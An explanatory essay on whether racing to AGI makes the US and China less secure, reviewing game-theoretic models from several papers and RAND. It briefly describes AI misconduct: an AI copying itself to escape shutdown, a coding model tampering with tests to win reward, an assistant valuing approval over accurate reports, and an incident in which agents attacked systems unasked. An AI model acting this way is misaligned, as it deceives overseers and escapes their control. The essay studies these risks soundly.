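# The argument that racing to AGI makes the racing states less secure

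## The race to AGI and the case for winning it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks and can act on its own. The heads of the leading American AI companies expect it within years. Most of them, along with a number of US politicians, have argued that the United States must develop it before China does. Some researchers argue instead that a state that races to AGI makes itself less safe, whether it wins or loses, and that the United States and China therefore each have a selfish reason to forgo the technology if the other does.

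### The terms of the dispute

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the most competent humans in every field, and adds that such a system can pursue complicated goals by itself over long periods. It could, for example, take over a drug-development programme and run it for a year, reading the literature, designing the trials and hiring laboratories for the bench work.

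Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs. An AGI could replace the staff of a weapons laboratory, while a superintelligence might produce a working design that none of those staff could understand. Some researchers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to be short, because an AGI could do AI research. It would help to build a better system, which would do the research faster still, and so on. They call this loop recursive self-improvement or, if it runs very fast, an intelligence explosion.

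Loss of control means people can no longer correct, constrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. For example, if the system has already copied itself onto machines its operator doesn't know about, shutting down the original won't stop the copies.

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 definition Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt, wrote of "complete world domination". Such a lead is very hard to gain between nuclear powers because of second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines are the standard example. An attacker who cannot find them must expect retaliation even if the first strike goes well, and so has little reason to attack. AI would give a decisive advantage over such a rival only if it could also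 defeat the deterrent, for example by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher at once.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and provoke a response. A country that builds a missile shield may want only to protect itself. But its neighbour fears that its own missiles will no longer deter anyone, so it builds more, and the country with the shield ends up facing a larger arsenal. A very large government AI project could set off the same sequence.

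Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a state competing in AI is racing only if its main aim in AI is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American aim of staying ahead of China in technology generally, which they think the United States can pursue without such a race.

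### How capable AI is in December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. By January 2026 METR had put one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, at about four hours. METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart as it stood before November. That month METR added far longer tasks and found some abilities still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models do worse where success depends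 on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Even so, AI has begun to speed up its own development. The AI company Anthropic gave METR unusual access in October. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers to go faster.

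### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case most starkly in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 and reportedly influential among US policymakers. He compared the military importance of superintelligence to that of nuclear weapons, and wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't", a line that Katzke and Futerman quote. He thought China was still very much in the running, and so concluded that the survival of the free world was at stake and that the United States and its allies had to keep their lead. This was his position in 2024, before most of the progress that METR has measured.

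In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He called for an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year the Soviet Union dissolved and left the democracies without a serious rival. In an essay opposing the strategy, the physicist Max Tegmark reports that others privately call it "crush China".

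Amodei gives the fullest version of this reasoning in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He asks the reader to imagine 50 million people appearing in a data centre, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to think ten times as fast as anyone else. He writes that if one state's military owned this workforce, states with nothing like it would have about as much chance as mice at war with humans.

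Amodei isn't sure that the weaker side could rely on the threat of nuclear retaliation. Powerful AI might find its submarines, manipulate the people who operate its weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. He grants that all of this may prove infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that. His argument rests on the size of the possible loss and does not show that AI can do any of these things.

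Amodei doesn't expect much from other defences either. Only comparably powerful AI could match the attacker's drones and cyberattacks, and recursive self-improvement may prevent other countries from building it, since the leader can use each generation of AI to build the next and draw further ahead. The important question is therefore who enters this loop first. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and combines an autocratic government with a working surveillance state. Even a stable balance between AI powers would not satisfy him, because each autocracy could use its AI to repress its own population more or less for ever. This last worry is about freedom more than American security, but advocates of racing often fail to separate the two.

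In January Amodei called the idea of agreeing to stop developing powerful AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building it is too simple and the potential gains too large. If every democracy stopped, authoritarian states would continue, and he saw no way to enforce a promise to stop. He proposed instead to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which it is several years behind in producing, and to use some of the resulting lead to proceed more cautiously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who set out the case for racing before arguing against it, add two arguments in its favour. The first is that AGI that does what people intend would bring cures and economic growth, which are better to have early. The second is that safety researchers may learn most from advanced systems, both by studying them and by using them as assistants, so slowing AI development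 would also slow safety work.

Amodei has since changed his mind about part of this. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI's contribution to building the next AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wants outside evaluators to work inside every leading company, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as compliance can be verified. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, treats the essay as a reversal of Amodei's January view that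 slowing down was impossible.

Amodei's plan partly reverses his position, since he now favours a slower race but still wants the democracies to win it. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he presents the plan as a way to gain time for safety work without giving up the American lead, and that he also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Four months earlier, his company, Anthropic, had published a policy paper in which it held that democracies must lead in developing AI.

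### Four assumptions

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions underneath the case for racing.

1. AGI, or some other very powerful form of AI, is feasible soon. If it were a century away, nobody would need to hurry.
2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive advantage. AGI would automate most labour, the automated labour would speed up growth and invention, and superiority in both would turn into military superiority.
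3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage. The usual fear is of an authoritarian state that makes its rule worldwide and permanent, but any hostile state with such a lead would be a grave threat.
4. Some other state is already racing, or soon will be. A country without a rival could take its time.

If all four hold, each state seems to do better by racing whatever the other does, which is the structure of a prisoner's dilemma.

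Opponents of racing mostly don't dispute that AGI is feasible, and events have made that harder to dispute. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have moved considerably earlier since then. In June 2026, Amodei wrote that another year or two of the same trends would probably produce what he calls "powerful AI".

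The case for winning the race depends far more on the claim that AGI would give a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a race needs a finishing line. Nobody speaks of a race for GDP, because a country that falls behind in GDP can stay safe and catch up later. If AGI gives no decisive advantage, coming second to China would be a similar setback, and most of the urgency would disappear. According to Katzke and Futerman, a new capability would have to arrive suddenly to give such an advantage, since during a gradual climb other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity, or see the danger early and interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal lead in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances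 also decide wars. He does not want the United States to stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume for much of their paper that a rival is racing, and dispute this only later. Rendall and colleagues (2026) do not think China is yet committed to a race to superintelligence.

### Self-interest, and what a state would forgo

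The argument against racing to AGI is that racing is bad for the state that races. This is narrower than the common argument that building AGI endangers humanity, and it doesn't require anyone in Washington or Beijing to put humanity first. Tegmark, for example, says that the entente strategy works against US national security interests, whatever one's ethics.

Katzke and Futerman argue against racing from its proponents' own premises, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and care above all about their own survival. A technology that could overwhelm a superpower's forces could also overwhelm the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. A nuclear-armed rival that saw the project coming would have reason to attack before it was finished. And the few people in command of such a system would hold unprecedented power at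 home. Each of these dangers grows as the advantage becomes more decisive, so proponents of racing cannot answer them by stressing how much there is to win.

The appeal to self-interest also needs fewer premises. Showing that the United States *morally* ought to race requires the further premise that the world would be better off if it won. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set that version aside as more demanding, though they believe their objections defeat it as well. In practice, an agreement is also more likely if each side would want it out of self-interest. But an argument from self-interest depends on how likely the risks are. If a state could expect to keep control of its AI, avoid a war and hold its lead, the same reasoning would favor racing.

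The critics differ on what the two states should forgo. Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence because it offers the clearest route to a decisive military advantage. They suggest AGI might strengthen a country mainly by spreading through its economy, in which case the state that built it first would not necessarily benefit most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write about AGI but say their argument covers any AI powerful enough to give a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues describe states as racing towards AGI, but say it is the superintelligence that may soon follow that could escape control altogether. Amodei's "powerful AI", which is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs in millions of copies, goes beyond AGI in some respects.

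What a state gives up by holding back depends on whether it forgoes AGI or only superintelligence. If it forgoes only superintelligence, it can still have much of what AI companies promise, and Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Forgoing AGI would also mean losing the automated scientists and workers that forecasts of rapid growth depend on, and halting research that the state's leading companies are already doing. But a promise to stop at AGI works only if there is a safe distance between AGI and superintelligence. If AGI turned itself into superintelligence within months, the promise would protect nobody for long, and METR's finding that AI already speeds up AI research makes that distance harder to count on.

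## The argument as a choice between racing and restraint

A state deciding whether to race has to guess what its rival will do. Critics of racing disagree about how much the decision depends on that guess, but they share most of their premises.

1. Superintelligence, or an AGI that soon leads to it, would give a decisive advantage to a state that controlled it.
2. Its builder might lose control of it.
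3. A rival might attack the project before it was finished.
4. The people in command of it might seize power at home.
5. Racing makes these dangers worse, because it leaves less time and encourages secrecy.
6. Together the dangers outweigh what a state would gain by having the technology when its rival does not.
7. Each state can become confident enough that the other is holding back.

Each state therefore does best to hold back as long as the other does. Most of the dispute is about the last two premises. A government can accept that all the dangers are real and still think the prize is worth the risk, or want restraint but doubt that its rival will keep its word.

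Katzke and Futerman describe war, loss of control and the concentration of power as successive barriers, all of which a state must get past to win anything. A state with an 80% chance of getting past each one would get past all three only about half the time.

Tegmark draws the most sweeping conclusion. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. If he is right, a state should forgo AGI whatever its rival does, since it gains nothing by being the one to build a machine that nobody can control. This version of the argument holds only if loss of control is close to certain. Even then, holding back alone would not protect a state whose rival went ahead.

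Katzke and Futerman argue that a state should forgo superintelligence if its rival does, and should race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each would rather share a stag than eat a rabbit, but a hunter who expects the other to go after a rabbit should do the same. Hunting together and hunting apart are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing course alone. Because both prefer the stag, the only obstacle to hunting together is doubt about whether the other will cooperate.

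In a prisoner's dilemma, both states still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each does best by racing while the other holds back. Inspectors who can show each side that the other is keeping its promise may be enough to sustain an agreement in a trust dilemma. But in a prisoner's dilemma, a state that is sure of its rival's restraint still wants to cheat, so an agreement needs penalties heavy enough to deter cheating.

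### Granting the racers their assumptions

Katzke and Futerman argue from the racers' own premises, a method they call an internal critique. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, arguing only that it is more likely if those premises are true. The first superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it could outmatch every army and every other advanced AI system of its day, which would require AI to have been improving extremely fast. At that pace, its developers would have little time to find new ways of controlling it when the old ones stopped working.

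If proponents of racing reply that AI will improve gradually and leave time to fix problems, they also weaken the case for hurrying, because a rival could then keep up. But the argument is an internal critique, so it works only on people who hold the assumptions it starts from. A government that wants AGI for economic growth, or for an ordinary military edge, can ignore most of it. A proponent of racing can also accept the whole argument, including that racing makes disaster more likely, and still put the chance of losing control at 1%.

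The argument assumes that states care above all about survival, which implies that they don't want to dominate others for its own sake. Scholars of international relations call this view defensive realism. Such a government gains nothing from superintelligence if no rival is building it, so it has no reason to take on the risks. But a government that wants dominance for its own sake has a motive to race even when it feels perfectly safe. Proponents of racing usually describe their aims as defensive, but Amodei's "eternal 1991" is a hope for lasting superiority, and Katzke and Futerman cite it as the sort of thing that gives China and Russia grounds for alarm.

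Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also start from the racers' assumptions, and much of their case rests on how many separate things could go wrong. Misaligned AGI, meaning AGI with goals its makers did not intend, could take over. People in charge of an obedient AGI could use it to seize world power. A frightened rival could start a preventive war. A run of smaller disruptions could bring down institutions that depend on one another. Or people under competitive pressure could gradually hand over decisions to obedient AI until they no longer controlled anything important. Solving alignment, the technical problem of making AI act as its makers intend, would remove only the first of these dangers. Addressing the others requires laws, treaties and changes in institutions, which faster AI research does little to speed up. Some of the dangers could also arise long after the first AGI, so a state that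 reached AGI safely could still face them.

The five dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to deal with the rest. Mutual restraint between two governments might not remove them all, because companies competing inside one country could also gradually hand over control to AI unless the restraint extended to those companies.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They consider this case unrealistic, because no state is certain to race and because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too. This is a reasonable point about the present, but it leaves their conclusion conditional, much like Katzke and Futerman's, because it does not rule out racing against a rival that has clearly decided to race.

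Rendall and colleagues write mainly for scholars of international relations and do not use game theory. They warn that a state that races could lose, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. Even a government that is sure it can control superintelligence could lose the race, since at most one side can win and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States. If China has not yet committed to a race, an American sprint could turn it into the competitor the United States was trying to beat.

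Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner's 2024 argument that a healthy lead is good for safety because the leader can use part of it for extra alignment work. They reply that this assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without a Chinese attack, and could then frighten China into accepting American safety rules or disarm it with bearable losses. It also assumes that the US government would want such rules, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. Only the last objection depends on who is president.

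### Choosing the smaller risk

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how a state might gamble with human survival for selfish reasons. The United States is close to being able to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which would end in either loss of control or a decisive Chinese advantage, outcomes the United States considers equally bad. The United States decides to build because it sees a 10% risk of disaster in building and a 20% risk in holding back.

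If an agreement with inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%, holding back would be half as risky as building. The same selfish reasoning would then favour restraint, even if the United States had not changed its views on the safety of AI or China's intentions.

On these terms, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the chance of its rival building superintelligence is lower than its own chance of losing control of one it built. An imperfect agreement can meet that condition, but it has to be stricter the more a government trusts its engineers to keep control. If Washington put its own chance of losing control at 1%, it would need to be more than 99% sure that China would not build superintelligence.

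The example is deliberately simple. It leaves out the possibility of a war over the American project or a seizure of power at home, and it assumes that China would be no threat once the United States had built its system. These simplifications make building look safer than it would be. The example also leaves out the wealth and medicine that a controlled superintelligence might bring, which would favor building.

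It also treats Chinese domination and the end of humanity as equally bad, which many people would not. Katzke and Futerman recall the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk setting fire to the atmosphere with the first atomic test. Their argument doesn't require a government to agree with him, but a government that did would be much more willing to hold back.

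### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

A payoff table gives each side a score for each combination of choices. Katzke and Futerman give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Read in the usual order, with the row player's score first, their table gives 2 to a state that holds back while its rival races, and 0 to the rival. A state would then do better by holding back whatever its rival did (10 against 0, or 2 against 1), and there would be no dilemma. Their text describes the opposite, so they seem to have swapped the two entries.

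If racing alone is worth 2 and holding back alone is worth 0, the table is a trust dilemma. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, a state expects 10*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman use this kind of reasoning to argue that verification could be far from perfect and still work. The conclusion depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth 3, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but each state would need to think its rival more likely than not to hold back.

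Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a trust dilemma more gradually, starting with payoffs that a proponent of racing might accept and revising them one at a time. The scores below are for one state, and the other state's are the same with the roles reversed.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
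| A race is more dangerous than proponents think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, but it doesn't change what either state should do. If its rival holds back, a state still gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The states are still in a prisoner's dilemma. So it isn't enough to show that an AI race would be terrible for everyone, because a government can agree and still conclude that it must race.

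The next revision lowers the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not get a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is strictly true, but a state still loses nothing by racing against a restrained rival and gains a point by racing against a racer, so any doubt that the rival will hold back makes racing the better choice. Only the last revision, which raises the reward for mutual restraint to 5, gives a state a reason to hold back. A state should then do so if it thinks the chance of its rival also holding back is greater than one in three.

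The extra two points represent the lower risk of catastrophe, and perhaps of war, that cooperation and deterrence would bring. They are the value of an arrangement that already works, so they aren't evidence that the two states would manage to set one up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order.

A state that races alone can also lose control of its AI or be attacked before it finishes. If those dangers lower the value of racing alone below 3, they are enough by themselves to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, even if the winner would gain a decisive advantage. This is in effect Katzke and Futerman's argument, and it requires showing that a lone racer would be in serious danger even with no competitor hurrying it. That is harder than showing that a close race is dangerous.

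*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, uses nuclear weapons to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. Suppose a bomb costs 1 to build, and a state that has it alone can take 2 from its rival. A state then gains 1 if only it builds, loses 2 if only its rival builds, and loses 1 if both build and reach a standoff. Each state does better by building whatever the other does, so the decision to build is a prisoner's dilemma. The essay explains that, under a few assumptions, the decision to use the bomb is instead a stag hunt, in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other.

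Which of these cases AI resembles depends on when the harm comes. If a superintelligence could escape as soon as it worked, building one would be more like launching a missile than stockpiling it, and a state would not want to build one first. If its builder could control it, it would be like a bomb in storage, which does its owner little damage, and states would again be tempted to cheat.

### How bad losing control would have to be

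*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives the payoffs from a formula, so readers can see what would turn one game into another. Its co-authors include Dung and the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The paper claims that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, which is a weaker claim than Tegmark's.

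The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses once, either to pause or to race. Its choice sets its safety level *s*, the chance that its superintelligence will stay under control if it wins. Pausing gives *s* = 1. Racing gives *s* = 0.85, a 15% risk of catastrophe that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. Four variables describe the situation:

- Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability, with 0 for parity.
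- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- *C* is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both states pay it, whichever of them is responsible.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead in capability settles who wins.

The expected utility of state *i* facing state *j* is:

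EU = P(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]

The first half covers the cases in which state *i* wins, and either keeps control and receives 1 or loses control and incurs a loss of *C*. The second half covers the cases in which its rival wins, where the rival's level of safety decides the result. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half at parity. Racing against a pausing rival gives a state a boost, B = (1 − *s*)/σ, which raises its chance of winning from P to P/(P + (1 − P)e^(−B)). If a state pauses while its rival races, its chance falls from P to P/(P + (1 − P)e^B).

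Setting the value of pausing equal to the value of racing yields the thresholds. Let *q* be the chance that the *other* state wins when both make the same choice. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if:

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × *q* − 1

It prefers to pause even while its rival races if:

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^B − 1) × *q* − 1

Each condition applies to both states, which makes four thresholds that divide the possibilities into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, losing control would be so harmful that both states pause. In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. In Preemption, only a race is stable, and the prisoner's dilemma falls within this world. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

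Suppose two equal rivals have everything at stake, so that *W* = 1, and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to about 82%, but each win carries the 15% risk, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). The two payoffs are equal when *C* is about 1.6. Above that, neither state wants to break a joint pause.

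A state would pause while its rival races only if *C* were above about 8.9. Pausing alone cuts its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, and it lowers the overall risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the reckless rival now wins 82% of the time. So the two states race when *C* is below 1.6, are in a trust dilemma when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and pause whatever the other does when it is above 8.9. Tegmark's conclusion holds only in the highest range, and Katzke and Futerman's in the wide middle one.

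A smaller prize makes restraint easier. With *W* = 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also makes restraint easier, because a dash for the finish is then less likely to succeed. At *W* = 1, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

A clear lead can prevent a joint pause. Suppose that *C* is 2, which is enough for equal rivals to keep a pause, and that the frontrunner has a lead of Δ = 0.2, so that it would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. At σ = 0.1, the frontrunner is willing to pause, even alone. But the laggard, which expects to lose anyway, will race unless *C* is above about 3.6. The lead that makes an American pause feasible may therefore also make China less willing to join it.

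When *W* = 1, winning the race is worth 1 and losing it safely is worth 0. A *C* of 1.6 means that a government considers losing control worse than losing safely to its rival, by 1.6 times the difference between winning and losing safely. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously may find that modest. In Katzke and Futerman's example, however, the United States considers Chinese domination exactly as bad as losing control. That makes *C* zero, and in this model states race when *C* is zero.

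The two analyses disagree because restraint means something different in each. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause still ends in superintelligence. The process is safer, but one state still wins, and a state that joins the pause has a 50% chance of living under its rival's decisive advantage. The model doesn't cover a world in which both states forgo the technology, which would remove the fear of a rival's dominance and should make restraint more attractive to a state that mainly wants to survive. It also leaves out war, so racing in the model carries no risk of an attack on a state's data centres. However, it assumes that a pause removes every risk of losing control, which makes pausing look better than it otherwise would.

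The thresholds also depend on the 15% risk assigned to racing. If that risk were 5%, the threshold for keeping a joint pause between equal rivals would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9. The threshold for pausing alone would fall from 8.9 to about 5.2, because in this model a less reckless race is also slower, so a state that paused would have a better chance of winning anyway.

### Two models from RAND

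Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have built simpler models whose results are less encouraging about restraint. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two identical countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less weight to safety. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and receive *A*. The other receives *B*, which is smaller in the cases the researchers think realistic but still positive, because that country can adopt the technology too. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first.

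If neither country accelerates, each has an even chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance by 0.5 − *x*, so it expects to gain (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and to lose *c*. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is larger, it is a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which a joint baseline and a joint race are both stable. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the expected gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6, so only a shared loss greater than 1.6 would deter a country from accelerating alone.

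In this model, a country should always accelerate if its rival does, because the model assumes that the cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country that holds back alone therefore makes nobody safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if two reckless projects were more dangerous than one. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a lone pause reduces the risk slightly, so a state with a high enough *C* will pause by itself.

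Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again and again until AGI arrives. In each round there is a chance *p* that it does not, and the countries collect some return on the AI they already have. If *G* is the return to each when neither accelerates, and *H* the return to a country that accelerates alone, they have reason to keep to the baseline when:

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *G* − *H*

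While AGI is far off, *p* is close to 1, the left side shrinks towards zero, and everyday returns determine the choice. As AGI comes nearer, the final prize and the final cost count for more. This makes cooperation easier if governments think the cost exceeds the gain from going first, and harder if they think the gain is larger. Each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does, but the threat is useless unless countries can detect cheating.

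Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the competition between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, which he sets up as a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would grow most by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. He then adds possible "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which strengthens the incentive to compete. Conditions that could support cooperation on nonproliferation appear only when he includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology to others.

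Root's result on pre-emptive strikes complicates Katzke and Futerman's argument that the danger of attack is a reason for restraint. Fear of attack can deter a state from starting a project, but it can also push a state to finish first or to strike first itself. Repeated play makes matters worse in Root's games, but Abraham and colleagues find that it can sustain cooperation if the countries gain enough from the AI they already have.

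In both RAND studies, as in the critics' case against racing, sufficiently large shared dangers could make cooperation rational, but none of these models can measure those dangers. Abraham and colleagues, like Roussel and colleagues, assume that somebody will eventually build the technology, so neither model tests the proposal that both states should forgo it.

### Whether leaders share their country's interest

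All of these games treat the United States and China as single actors, each with one set of interests. Roussel and colleagues concede that this is a simplification. An American president's party must also win an election every four years to keep the White House, which favours policies with quick results. An AI boom brings growth and prestige now, and any accident may happen under a later president.

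Rendall and colleagues observe that much of the lobbying for a race comes from the technology industry. They compare this with past cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from rivalry exaggerated a foreign threat. More troublingly, if superintelligence would give its controllers unprecedented power at home, as Katzke and Futerman argue, some leaders may want it for that power, which is also why their citizens should fear it. China's leaders do not face competitive elections, which can shorten a leader's planning horizon, but the temptation could be at least as strong for them.

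The objection is a good argument against predicting that governments will restrain themselves once they understand the game. It is weaker against the claim that racing is bad for the country, which legislators and voters can use to oppose a leader who wants to race. It also applies to some dangers more than others. A leader might benefit from the concentration of power, and might leave office before a technological lead ran out. But loss of control or a nuclear war could kill the leader along with everyone else, so a leader who believes in the danger and expects it soon has largely the same interests as the country.

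That belief is far from assured. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are well informed, whereas Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite a March 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 people asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, a poll that year in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. These show that concern has spread, but not that any government's *C* has passed the threshold, since a worried government can open a safety institute and still race. Roussel and colleagues themselves still see limited room for a moratorium.

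## Whether AGI could be controlled, and why the answer decides the argument

Losing control of an AI system would be terrible, but the danger affects a government's decision only as far as the government thinks it likely. Katzke and Futerman's example compares a 10% chance that the United States would lose control of a superintelligence with a 20% chance that China would build one. If the chance of losing control were 90%, building would be self-destructive, since holding back carries at most a 20% risk of disaster. If the chance of losing control were 0.1%, the United States should build even if it considered Chinese domination only a hundredth as bad as losing control.

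Between these extremes, the answer depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose Chinese domination is a third as bad as losing control, and a Chinese system is as likely as an American one to escape control. On a scale where certain loss of control scores 100, the expected harm is then 8 from holding back and 10 from building, so the United States should hold back. If domination is half as bad, holding back scores 11 and the United States should build. Two officials could therefore agree on every technical question about AI and still disagree about racing. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they reason like the people in the Cold War who thought it "better dead than Red".

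### Why control might fail

Developers train a model rather than writing its goals into it directly. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, they reward the model for results that stand in for what they want. Rendall and colleagues compare the danger to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom kept fetching water until the house flooded. A coding model rewarded whenever its program passes the tests may learn to tamper with the tests. It might understand what its trainers meant and still do this, because they rewarded passing the tests. Rendall and colleagues cite the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, among others, as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

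Even a well-chosen reward can teach the wrong goal. Trainers can see what a system does but usually not why, and many goals produce the same behaviour. An assistant that always gives its trainers accurate reports may have learned to value accuracy, or only to value approval. Nobody could tell which until the assistant had to report to someone who couldn't check its work.

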